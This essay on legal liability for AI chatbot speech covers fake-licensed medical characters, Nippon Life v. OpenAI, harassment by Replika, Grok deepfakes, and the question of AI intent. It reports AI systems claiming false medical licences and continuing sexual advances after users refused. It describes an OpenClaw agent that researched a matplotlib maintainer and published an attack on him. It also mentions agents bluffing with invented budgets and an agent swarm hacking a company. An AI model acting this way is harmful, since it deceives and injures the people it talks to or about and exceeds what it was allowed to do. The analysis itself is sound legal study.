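On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk to characters that other users have created. McDermott's *Character flaw*, a law firm's analysis, calls the suit a new form of enforcement because it relies on the state's Medical Practice Act instead of a statute about AI. The state wants an injunction against the unlawful practice of medicine, and the Act lets a court grant one without evidence that the practice injured anyone.

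The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a department investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told her he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. She mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if she could assess whether medication might help, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She said she had trained at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When he asked about Pennsylvania, she claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

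Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026. This figure shows that the character was popular, but not how many users wanted treatment or believed she was a doctor.

A woman who said all this to a patient in a consulting room would plainly be breaking the law. Character.AI says its user-created characters are fictional and intended for entertainment (Michigan Public, 2026). An actress who plays a psychiatrist and recites a licence number on stage commits no offence, because the audience knows it is watching a play. The investigator had also created a character before he talked to Emilie, so the company could argue that both sides were playing parts.

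An actress who sits alone with a member of the audience, listens to his symptoms and insists that she really is licensed in his state has probably stopped performing. The user asked Emilie a factual question about the real world, and her answer was false. The fiction defence would be stronger if she had answered that she was only a character. It is also stronger when a user invents an illness for a story than when he describes his own depression.

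Other companion characters have behaved like Emilie. In June 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported on a trial by the news organisation Spotlight PA, which had searched for ten popular companion and role-playing services. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. "Dr. Jenna", an existing Talkie character with more than 37,000 "connectors", gave the number 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances. One reporter's trial can't establish how often any of these systems fails, but it suggests that developers can prevent the behaviour.

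The services failed in different ways. A character on Replika first said that it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. It gave a licence number only after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. Kindroid explained that its model gives a number to fit the role, just as it would invent a patient history, and that the model has no access to the medical board's registry. This explains well why the number is false, but it also makes the failure predictable, which would not help Kindroid in a negligence suit.

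These results expose a weakness in New York's amended bill. A user who types "you are a doctor" into an ordinary set-up screen has not defeated any safeguard, but the bill also excuses impersonation that results from a user intentionally circumventing the terms of service. An operator could forbid users to create doctor characters, leave the set-up screen unchanged, and blame the user whenever one appeared. A better exception would apply only when a user gets round a safeguard that normally works.

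Most of the services rely on disclaimers. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she wasn't convinced users take them in. Both versions of the New York bill reject disclaimers saying that the chatbot is not human. But a court deciding whether there was any impersonation might still consider a label saying that everything a character says is fiction.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, citing high costs, potential litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had more than $50 million in debt and planned to auction its assets, starting with a $20 million bid from Disney (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Two days later, a group of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the court that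 any sale must address child safety, users' data and chatbots posing as doctors (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, with an exception for governments enforcing health and safety laws. Pennsylvania can therefore probably continue to seek its injunction. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. If a new owner takes over the characters, an order against Character Technologies may achieve little unless it also binds the buyer, so the states have good reason to intervene in the sale.

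Some legislatures have passed stricter rules for mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Illinois's 2025 law reserves therapy for licensed professionals and forbids them to let an AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, though they may let a supervised trainee do so. Illinois thus treats the rules for people as a minimum and adds to them. One possible justification is that a trainee can owe duties to a client and answer for breaking them. Athni (2026) notes that scholars debate whether systems with no such duty or accountability should fill the role of a medical professional.

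### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In the main American case on legal advice, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence through ChatGPT. It filed the complaint in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The dispute is about the advice itself, and nobody in the case claims that ChatGPT posed as a lawyer.

Graciela Dela Torre claimed disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life stopped paying in 2021, she sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a settlement and gave up all further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT concluded that he was, and she dismissed her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case.

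The judge refused in February 2025, finding that her second thoughts were not a valid reason. She then added Nippon Life to another lawsuit, in which the company counts 44 motions and similar filings and 14 separate requests for the court to take notice of supposed facts. The company alleges that she prepared all of them with ChatGPT. One filing cited a decision called *Carr v. Gateway*, but the reference led to a different case, which was about overtime pay. Nippon Life is seeking about $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

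The unlicensed-practice claim rests on Illinois's Attorney Act, under which "no person" may practise law without a licence. Illinois courts count preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" as legal practice. Kalish (2026) writes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that this would be "an open-and-shut case" if a friend had given Dela Torre the same help. She was free to represent herself, but that exemption doesn't cover the people who help her.

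Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, reaches a similar conclusion with a weaker argument. She relies on *Togstad v. Vesely*, a 1980 Minnesota decision that a person becomes a lawyer's client by seeking and receiving advice on which a reasonable person would rely. Because that case involved someone who was already a lawyer, it doesn't determine what a layperson may say, though it helps distinguish personal advice from general information. Illinois's definition is better support, since a friend who drafted dozens of court papers would be practising law under almost any reading of it.

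It is less clear what the friend would owe Nippon Life. The Attorney Act treats unlicensed practice as contempt of court, and its main purpose is to protect clients. In an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court explained the licence requirement as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Dela Torre relied on the advice, but her opponent is the one suing. A court could find that the friend had practised law unlawfully and still refuse to award Nippon Life $10 million.

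Nippon Life may also have chosen the wrong statute. A separate Illinois law from 1917 forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish calls it the obvious fit, but the insurer didn't rely on it. Under that law, a court could ask directly what OpenAI provides to its customers, without imagining ChatGPT as a friend.

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that Nippon Life should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* quotes the company's argument that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and "to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so". If that is right, she wrote her own motion, and ChatGPT was more like a form book or a word processor than like the friend.

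The Georgetown professor Jonah Perlin told Pierga that people who represent themselves have always used form books. A chatbot can also read a letter from a user's lawyer and tell her that he is manipulating her, which a form book cannot do. The argument that a chatbot is a tool like a form book is fairly good when it formats a motion the user has already decided to file, but much weaker when it helps persuade her to file it.

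OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life's other two claims require. Those claims are that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement and helped her abuse the court process. Nippon Life replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, shown by how it trained the model. It cites the scholars Gervais and Nay on signs of intent in AI agents. The unlicensed-practice claim depends much less on this dispute.

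Eran Kahana argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that the case is really about product liability. Pierga quotes his criticism that OpenAI built a system with "no such refusal architecture" to keep it from moving from legal information to legal practice. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit tailored legal advice. But users may not read the terms, and the prohibition does little if the chatbot still answers the question.

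The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and there have been no reports of a ruling since.

### Licensing and the First Amendment

A state that forbids unlicensed people to give advice is restricting speech, rather than regulating conduct as it does when it forbids them to cut hair. The Supreme Court has become less willing to let states avoid the First Amendment by calling advice a professional service.

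*Lowe v. SEC* (1985) concerned Christopher Lowe, an investment adviser who had lost his registration after several convictions but kept publishing newsletters about shares. The Court let him continue because the federal statute exempted genuine publications and his newsletters contained no advice for individual clients. Justice Byron White would have decided the case on constitutional grounds. He thought someone practises a profession if they take charge of a client's affairs and claim to exercise judgment for that client's needs. He considered a licensing rule a restriction on speech when that personal connection is missing.

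A chatbot clearly responds to the tenant's particular needs, but it is less certain that it claims to exercise judgment on her behalf. That may depend on how the company presents it. White's distinction would protect a published guide to eviction law and leave a chatbot called "your AI lawyer" open to regulation, but it gives no certain answer for ChatGPT.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court rejected the idea that professional speech is a separate category with less protection. California had required licensed pregnancy centres to tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court ruled against both requirements. It still allowed states to regulate professional conduct in ways that only incidentally affect speech, and gave malpractice law as an example. The Court also objected that the notice for unlicensed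 centres could drown out a centre's own message. Both versions of S7263 require a notice in letters at least as large as the largest other text on the website, so a company could make the same objection.

The Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors (attempts to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity). Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment. The Court held that because Chiles only talked to her clients, the ban as applied to her restricted speech based on viewpoint, and it sent the case back to be judged under a more demanding test. An ordinary licensing law doesn't favour a viewpoint. It forbids an unlicensed neighbour to give a tenant legal advice, whether he tells her to fight or to move out. *Chiles* therefore threatens rules about what a chatbot may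 say on a disputed subject more than it threatens licensing rules.

A New York case is closer to the tenant's situation. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train people who were not lawyers, including a pastor, to give free advice on answering debt-collection suits. In 2022 a trial judge blocked the state from enforcing its licensing law against them. In 2025 a federal appeals court agreed that the law restricted their speech, but held that the judge had applied too strict a standard because the restriction didn't depend on the message, and sent the case back. If the pastor eventually wins the right to give such advice, companies will argue that their chatbots should have it too.

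False claims to hold a licence get far less protection, because states may punish fraud. The amended New York text and Pennsylvania's case against Emilie are therefore much easier to defend than Nippon Life's request to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice throughout Illinois.

### People who cannot afford a professional

The strongest objection to using licensing law in this way is that it would forbid accurate answers to people who have nobody else to ask. The tenant is behind on her rent and can't afford a lawyer. If the chatbot refuses to apply the notice rule to her papers, she may lose her home over a defect that anyone with legal training would have spotted.

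Many people are in her position. Pierga reports that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. According to Kalish, two studies found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. Kahana, who is very critical of OpenAI, accepts that the demand for legal help from AI exists because the legal system fails the people it should protect.

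The evidence on quality is mixed. In a study Kraschnewski co-wrote, physicians judged the diagnoses of common AI models accurate about 76% of the time. She told White that the error rate was more than double that of an average physician, which is a good reason for people who have a doctor to prefer the doctor. The figure is much less informative for people who would otherwise use a search engine or get no advice, because it doesn't compare the models with either alternative. It also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones.

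Bad advice can be costly for people with little money. Pierga describes a Missouri court that penalised a man $10,000 for an appeal that cited cases an AI had invented. A client whose lawyer did that could complain to the bar and sue for malpractice, but a chatbot's user usually has to pay the penalty alone.

Dela Torre's case is a poor example of the objection, since her lawyer had given her the right answer and ChatGPT allegedly replaced it with bad advice. But a ban broad enough to prevent that would also block the accurate answer to the tenant, so her case is a poor argument for the original text of S7263 too.

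Other countries show that a state can protect people from impostors without banning amateur advice. In England anyone may give legal advice, even for money. The law reserves only certain tasks, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, and makes it a crime to pretend to be a solicitor or a registered doctor. Germany reserves advice on individual cases for qualified advisers but lets people help relatives, neighbours and close friends for free, so the friend who would be in trouble in Illinois might be acting lawfully there. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court allowed an online contract generator because it assembled standard clauses and did not examine the customer's individual case. China is stricter about medicine. Its 2022 rules on online consultations forbid using AI software to impersonate or replace doctors.

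The objection has no force against a ban on false credentials, since a poor patient gains nothing from an invented licence number and may rely on bad advice because of it. It is very strong against a ban on all personal advice, which would remove the good answers along with the bad.

For personal advice, it would be better for courts to ask whether a careful lawyer or doctor could have given the same answer than whether an unlicensed neighbour could have. The tenant's chatbot would pass this test, but one that encouraged Dela Torre to reopen a settled case after her lawyer had explained why she couldn't would probably fail. The test would resemble malpractice law, which *NIFLA* expressly left in place, and would give companies a reason to make their chatbots more accurate instead of less helpful.

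The drawback is that malpractice law applies mainly after someone has been harmed, and a family like Bowen Wan's would still have to prove that the advice caused the death. Licensing exists partly because patients can't judge a doctor's competence in advance. A state could address this problem by testing particular systems for particular tasks. Utah began something similar in January 2026, when it agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew certain prescriptions under a waiver of state rules.

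## Harassment and threats

Harassment usually takes more than one sentence, unlike libel or unlicensed legal advice, which can take just one. This is because most harassment law concerns a pattern of behaviour and its effect on the target. A court applying the human-speaker test therefore has to decide which outputs belong to the same speaker before it can decide whether that speaker did anything wrong.

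### What the law means by harassment

Harassment laws most commonly cover a course of conduct aimed at a person. Colorado's stalking law covers anyone who repeatedly follows or contacts someone, or "makes any form of communication with another person", in a way that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and does cause it. England's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions, and it applies if the harasser knew or ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment. Canada's criminal offence is narrower because the target must reasonably fear for their safety.

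American law treats sexual harassment at work as a form of discrimination. A worker can sue the employer if a manager makes a promotion depend on sex (quid pro quo harassment), or if unwelcome sexual conduct is severe or pervasive enough to make the workplace hostile. Many courts also hold an employer responsible for harassment by customers if the employer knew or should have known about it and did nothing. If an office chatbot kept making sexual remarks to staff, a court could treat it much like a harassing customer, without asking what the chatbot intended.

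A threat needs no repetition. One letter promising to kill somebody can be enough.

### Counterman v. Colorado

From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened a new account. Some messages were mundane, such as an offer to get her something from the store. Others suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado charged him under its stalking law. The trial judge sent the case to a jury because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening, and the jury convicted him.

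In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court set aside the judgment that had upheld the conviction. The Court held that whether words are a threat depends on what they convey to the recipient, but that the speaker must also have been at least reckless about how they would come across, because a purely objective standard might deter lawful speech. It did not require intent because that would make real threats harder to prosecute and would probably add little protection for free speech.

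Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the case was really about stalking. In her view, repeated contact with an unwilling recipient deserves less protection than a single remark, and its content may not matter, as when someone keeps telephoning and hanging up. A speaker who has been blocked several times is also much less likely to break the law by accident.

Under her reasoning, a pattern of messages is easier to judge than a threat when the speaker is a machine, because a court can count the messages and the refusals without deciding how the speaker understood a particular sentence. But the majority treated the case as a threats case, so it did not settle what mental state the government must prove when messages are persistent and unwelcome but not threatening.

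### When a chatbot harasses its own user

Replika is a companion app that its maker, Luka, has marketed as "a companion who cares". In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) examined complaints that the app had made unwanted sexual advances. They collected 154,315 English-language reviews posted on the US Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and used software to select those with a negative tone, which left 35,105.

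Two people labelled a sample of 500 reviews and agreed almost perfectly on which ones complained of sexual harassment. The researchers defined sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour online that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo then sorted all 35,105 reviews and flagged 1,040. The researchers checked these by hand, rejected 240 as false alarms and analysed the remaining 800.

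Of the 800 reviews, 177 described persistent advances, often after the user had objected. In 106, Replika sent unwanted sexual photos or asked the user for pictures. In 93, users complained that it began a sexual conversation and then tried to sell a subscription, and in 85 they said that safety measures such as telling it to stop or choosing a non-romantic relationship had failed. A review could count in more than one group, and 317 gave too little detail to classify. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

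The 800 complaints are about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but that figure doesn't measure how often Replika users experience harassment. Most users never write a review, and unhappy users may be more likely to write one. The researchers didn't check the roughly 34,000 negative reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had not flagged, except for those in the sample. They also dropped the longest reviews, which probably removed some of the most detailed accounts. They had no chat logs, so they couldn't check what users or the chatbot had said.

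Replika's avatars could send selfies from around September 2022, and complaints peaked that December at 2.97% of the month's reviews. They fell after Luka restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, following action by Italy's data-protection authority. Publicity may have affected what people wrote, but the timing suggests that Luka's design choices caused much of the behaviour.

One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid advances and received them anyway. Under the human-speaker test, the comparison is a volunteer at a befriending service who promises to be like a brother to someone and then keeps propositioning her after she says no. In England he could soon be guilty of harassment if his conduct was serious enough. Colorado law would also require that she suffered serious emotional distress. Many of the reviews describe disgust or annoyance, which would probably not meet that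 requirement, but a few describe panic attacks and sleepless nights.

The reviews by minors describe behaviour that would be more serious from an adult. Many countries make it a crime for an adult to send sexual messages to a child, whether or not the child willingly takes part, but England's offence requires the adult to be seeking sexual gratification. A jury will readily infer that motive from a man's messages, but there is no reason to infer it from a chatbot's. The test therefore works here only if the imagined speaker has a motive that the chatbot lacks.

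One reviewer lost sleep over a message from Replika saying it would chase them. A chatbot can't chase anyone, and a user who understands this faces no real possibility of violence. But some reviewers thought employees were typing the messages, and in some cases the messages included claims that Replika was human or was watching through the camera. If whether a message is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, those claims make Replika's message much more like a threat from a person.

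### Closing the app and consenting to role-play

Luka could reply that an adult who dislikes the messages can close the app, or end them by deleting the account. Counterman, by contrast, kept finding new ways to reach a woman who had blocked him.

The law doesn't always expect people to protect themselves in this way, however. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), a case Sotomayor cites, the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail they found sexually provocative, even though they could have thrown it away. Leaving can also be hard for someone who has paid for a companion or depends on it. One reviewer had downloaded Replika because of anxiety and a constant need to vent. Namvarpour and colleagues compare such users to employees who put up with harassment to keep a job. The comparison is weak for most users, who don't lose their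 wages by deleting an app, but it is reasonable for the most dependent. The option to leave should therefore carry a lot of weight before a user objects and much less afterwards.

Role-play makes it harder to tell when a user has objected. Someone who selects "romantic partner" has agreed to some flirting, but one reviewer who paid for that setting complained that Replika "assaults using asterisk roleplay", meaning it narrated physical acts between asterisks. When people role-play together, agreeing to start doesn't mean agreeing to everything that follows, and either person can stop. But a "no" may also be part of the story, so a system that treated every refusal as real would ruin fiction the user wanted. People often solve this with a safeword, and the researchers recommend giving users one that always works.

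Refusal should also last longer than consent. A user who enjoyed an erotic story on Monday hasn't agreed to another when she asks for advice about her mother on Tuesday. But if she said on Monday that she only wanted friendship, she shouldn't have to say it again. Replika sometimes failed at this. One reviewer who had mentioned a boyfriend and asked only for friendship still received sexual messages on the second day, and a man who did the same could hardly excuse himself by saying he had forgotten.

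### When a user turns a chatbot on someone else

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. A separate AI Forensics study, reported by Computer Weekly, drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok over eight days. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of these showed people who presented as women. Those percentages don't measure how many images were unlawful, since some people may have asked for pictures of themselves, and a picture of someone in a swimsuit isn't necessarily an intimate image.

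The closest human comparison is an illustrator who takes requests in public and posts the drawings under his own name. If a stranger asks him to draw a real woman naked and he does, he has no reason to think that she agreed. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, explained that sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, even if AI had made it. Since 6 February 2026, creating such an image or asking for one has also been a crime. The test works better here than it does for Replika, because one picture is enough for an offence and the illustrator needn't have meant to humiliate her.

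X initially stressed users' responsibility. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. That is fair to the users but incomplete, because a client's guilt wouldn't excuse a human illustrator who made illegal images on request. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of people.

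Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, followed by the European Commission on 26 January and Britain's data-protection regulator on 3 February. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the illegal images that people made with the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search, so it leaves out much of what a chatbot produces in a private conversation. An illustrator who drew such an image in private would still be committing the new offence.

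In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes, and in October it was still publishing updates on the Grok investigation. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only better enforcement of its existing ones.

### An attack on a matplotlib volunteer

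Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use tools and work for long periods with little supervision. The AI Incident Database dates what followed to 11 February.

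Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an AI agent searched his coding history and personal information and published an attack on him on its blog. In the post of about 1,100 words, the agent called him insecure and prejudiced and claimed that he had rejected its code because AI threatened his sense of worth. In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

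The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence for autonomy is that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. The operator's account cannot be verified and does not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

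Suppose a rejected programmer had written both posts. Shambaugh calls what happened harassment, but a court probably wouldn't. Colorado's law concerns repeated communication *with* a person, and these posts were mainly about Shambaugh, although the agent linked to the first one in their discussion. Neither post threatened violence. The Canadian offence wouldn't apply either, because Shambaugh says he knew the author was an AI and so didn't take the post as a sign of an obsessive person who might want to hurt him.

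English law comes closest to treating the attack as harassment. In *Thomas v. News Group Newspapers* (2001), the Court of Appeal allowed a woman to pursue a harassment claim over a series of newspaper articles about her, but it regarded such cases as exceptional. Two angry blog posts about a code review are unlikely to qualify, so the attack probably passes the human-speaker test for harassment, though any false statements in the posts might be defamatory.

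That result will seem wrong to anyone who thinks agents should not do this to strangers. The attack also had some effect, since Shambaugh found that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. If the test is only a minimum standard, legislators could adopt a stricter rule for agents.

### One speaker or many

Nobody doubted that Counterman's messages belonged together, because one man sent them all, though from many accounts. MJ Rathbun used one account, but its operator kept switching between models from different companies. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw keeps an agent's persona, instructions and memories in text files and feeds the main ones to the model at every turn, so the operator can replace the model and keep the persona. The agent can also rewrite the files itself.

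The table shows how the number of speakers changes with the definition, using variations on the three cases.

| What counts as one speaker | Replika resumes its advances the day after a user says "stop" | Rathbun's operator changes models between two posts | Thirty users each get Grok to post one image of the same woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session | Two speakers | Two speakers, if each post has its own session | Thirty speakers |
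| The underlying model | One, unless Luka changed it overnight | Two | One |
| The persona or account | One | One | One |
| Whoever controls the system | One | One | One if that is the company, thirty if it is the users |

Treating each session as a separate speaker gives the worst results, because a chatbot could ignore a refusal every day and never form a pattern. Treating each model as a separate speaker makes the answer depend on software updates that the target can't see. The persona or account is a better starting point, because the target experiences it as one speaker. But it can't be the only criterion, or Counterman could have escaped liability by opening new accounts. When the personas differ, a court should ask whether the same person or company controls them.

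The choice matters in the Grok example, where no user has done anything to the woman more than once but she has received thirty images from one account. An illustrator who posted all thirty would have engaged in a course of conduct, even if each client had asked for only one.

In *Ferguson v. British Gas* (2009), the English Court of Appeal considered whether computer-generated letters could amount to harassment. British Gas kept sending bills and threats of legal action to a former customer who said she owed it nothing and had complained repeatedly. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The court refused to throw out her claim, noting that people were responsible for programming the computer and entering the information.

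*Ferguson* also suggests how to treat a chatbot whose new session doesn't carry over a user's refusal. Under the English Act, a court asks what a reasonable person with the same information would have thought. If only the new session counts as the speaker, it may have no record of the refusal. If the company counts as the speaker and stored Monday's conversation, it had the information and failed to use it.

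The test is harder to apply when many copies of a model are involved. If one operator runs a hundred agents and each publishes one attack on the same volunteer, a court can treat the attacks as a single campaign, as it would if he had paid a hundred people to write them. But if a hundred unconnected operators each run a copy of the same model, and each copy publishes one attack, there may be no course of conduct. A court would probably treat the posts as separate criticisms from a hundred strangers, even though the volunteer would be reading much the same post a hundred times.

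## Intent without a mind

Counting the speakers settles little if the wrong requires a state of mind and none of the speakers has one. Uthmeier had to assume that his imagined murderer wanted the Florida shooting to happen, and the comparison in the Raine case used a friend who wanted Adam to die. A company's lawyer can object to every such assumption with a short argument:

1. Many speech wrongs require a mental element, such as intent or knowledge.
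2. An AI has no mental element that the law recognises.
3. So an AI's words never complete one of these wrongs.

OpenAI uses a version of this argument in the Nippon Life case. As Kalish reports, the company says ChatGPT predicts the most appropriate sequence of words and that accusing it of "knowingly" inducing anything is "fundamentally incompatible with the nature of the technology".

### Where the argument holds

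Many speech wrongs require a mental element, but plenty do not. Pennsylvania can seek an injunction over Emilie's false medical licence without showing what anyone intended, and the Munich court stopped Google's false summaries without finding fault. The argument matters most for crimes such as threats and encouraging suicide, and for libels of public figures.

Whether an AI has the mental element a law requires depends partly on how the law defines that element. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never simply meant what goes on in somebody's head. One of their examples is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. A Virginia court held him to the sale because a reasonable person would have taken him seriously. Companies have no minds either, yet American courts have convicted them of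 crimes for more than a century.

Both examples still involve people. Zehmer was capable of meaning what he signed, and a company's guilt usually derives from an employee's. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let a jury add together what several employees knew, even if no single employee knew enough. But an employee still had to know each fact. When a chatbot produces a reply that nobody at the company expected, there may be no such employee knowledge to combine.

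The argument's last step has a bigger gap because it assumes that the words and the state of mind must belong to the same actor. Criminal law has long rejected this assumption. A man who kills someone by sending poison through an unsuspecting courier is a murderer. Likewise, someone who has a chatbot write threats and then sends them supplies the intent himself. The difficult cases are those in which a chatbot produces something harmful that no person wanted.

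Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that California and New York laws on the most advanced AI models refer to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if "committed by a human". Kolt argues that AI agents can comply with the law or violate it in practice, whatever their legal status. That is easier to accept for a rule against copying a file than for murder or theft, which require a particular state of mind. Whoever applies these statutes must therefore decide what the imagined human was thinking.

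There are at least five ways to supply the missing intent, and they can lead to different verdicts on the same output. Suppose a man of 24 tells a companion chatbot that he has decided to injure himself badly on Friday. The chatbot replies that the decision is brave and that it is proud of him. He goes through with it and survives. The company had trained the model to keep conversations going. It had found a few similar replies in its own tests, and in March another user's sister had complained about one. English law makes it a crime to encourage serious self-harm, but only if the speaker intends to, so whether a friend who wrote the same reply had committed the crime would depend on what the friend intended.

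### Inferring intent from behaviour

Courts infer intention from what people do. A man who tries the front door, then a window, then the skylight probably means to get in. Gervais and Nay argue that courts can draw similar inferences when an AI system persists and adapts, and they ran two experiments to test whether AI systems behave this way.

In one experiment, an AI agent had to build a small web service with a login while software it needed went missing, it lacked permission to use some files, and its settings became corrupted. Across fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. It finished most often when all the obstacles appeared at once, because it then abandoned its first plan entirely and sometimes changed programming language. In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence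 a hundred times. They always reached a deal, and they invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions.

The invented budgets are the more interesting result, because nobody had told the agents to bluff. The persistence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gervais and Nay gave the agent its goal. The trials show only that it pursued that goal, as a satnav does when it recalculates after a wrong turn. The dispute over the companion chatbot is about whether it had a harmful goal at all. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also designed and ran the experiments and did the first evaluation of the results with little human steering, which is a reason for other researchers to repeat them.

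Gervais and Nay propose that courts weigh five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the company deploys it. Independence and persistence are at least evidence of purpose. Opacity and deployment among children may be good reasons to make a company pay, but they don't show that the system was trying to do anything.

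Gervais and Nay accept much of this. They present the factors as grounds for treating conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, so a system might meet the standard in tort but not in criminal law. They also refuse to attribute a guilty mind to a machine, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) similarly acknowledge that their method of tracing culpability in AI systems is a "legal fiction".

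Nippon Life relies on Gervais and Nay, but according to Kalish, OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that the relevant question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. That test is too strict for tort law. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit down. The Washington Supreme Court held that he could be liable for battery if he was substantially certain that she would try to sit there, even if he didn't want to hurt her. But certainty is also a state of mind, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT can have the necessary knowledge. OpenAI's argument about desire is stronger against a charge of aiding a crime, because prosecutors usually have to show that an accomplice wanted the crime to succeed.

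OpenAI will find it harder to persuade a judge that its models only predict words because it has explained their behaviour by their goals. After a swarm of its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal and "going to extreme lengths" to achieve it. Nippon Life has cited OpenAI's report on the incident in a motion. Such language does not prove that OpenAI thinks its models have intentions, since an engineer can say that a lift wants to return to the ground floor without believing it. An agent in a test is also not the same as ChatGPT drafting a motion.

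Computer scientists have tried to turn desire into something that one can test. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a formal definition of intention in 2018. Write *a* for the action an agent chose, *b* for an alternative it passed over, and *O* for an outcome of *a*. Leaving out some refinements, the agent intended *O* if there is some *b* for which

expected value of *b*, with *O* guaranteed ≥ expected value of *a*

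An agent acted to bring about an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had that outcome been certain anyway.

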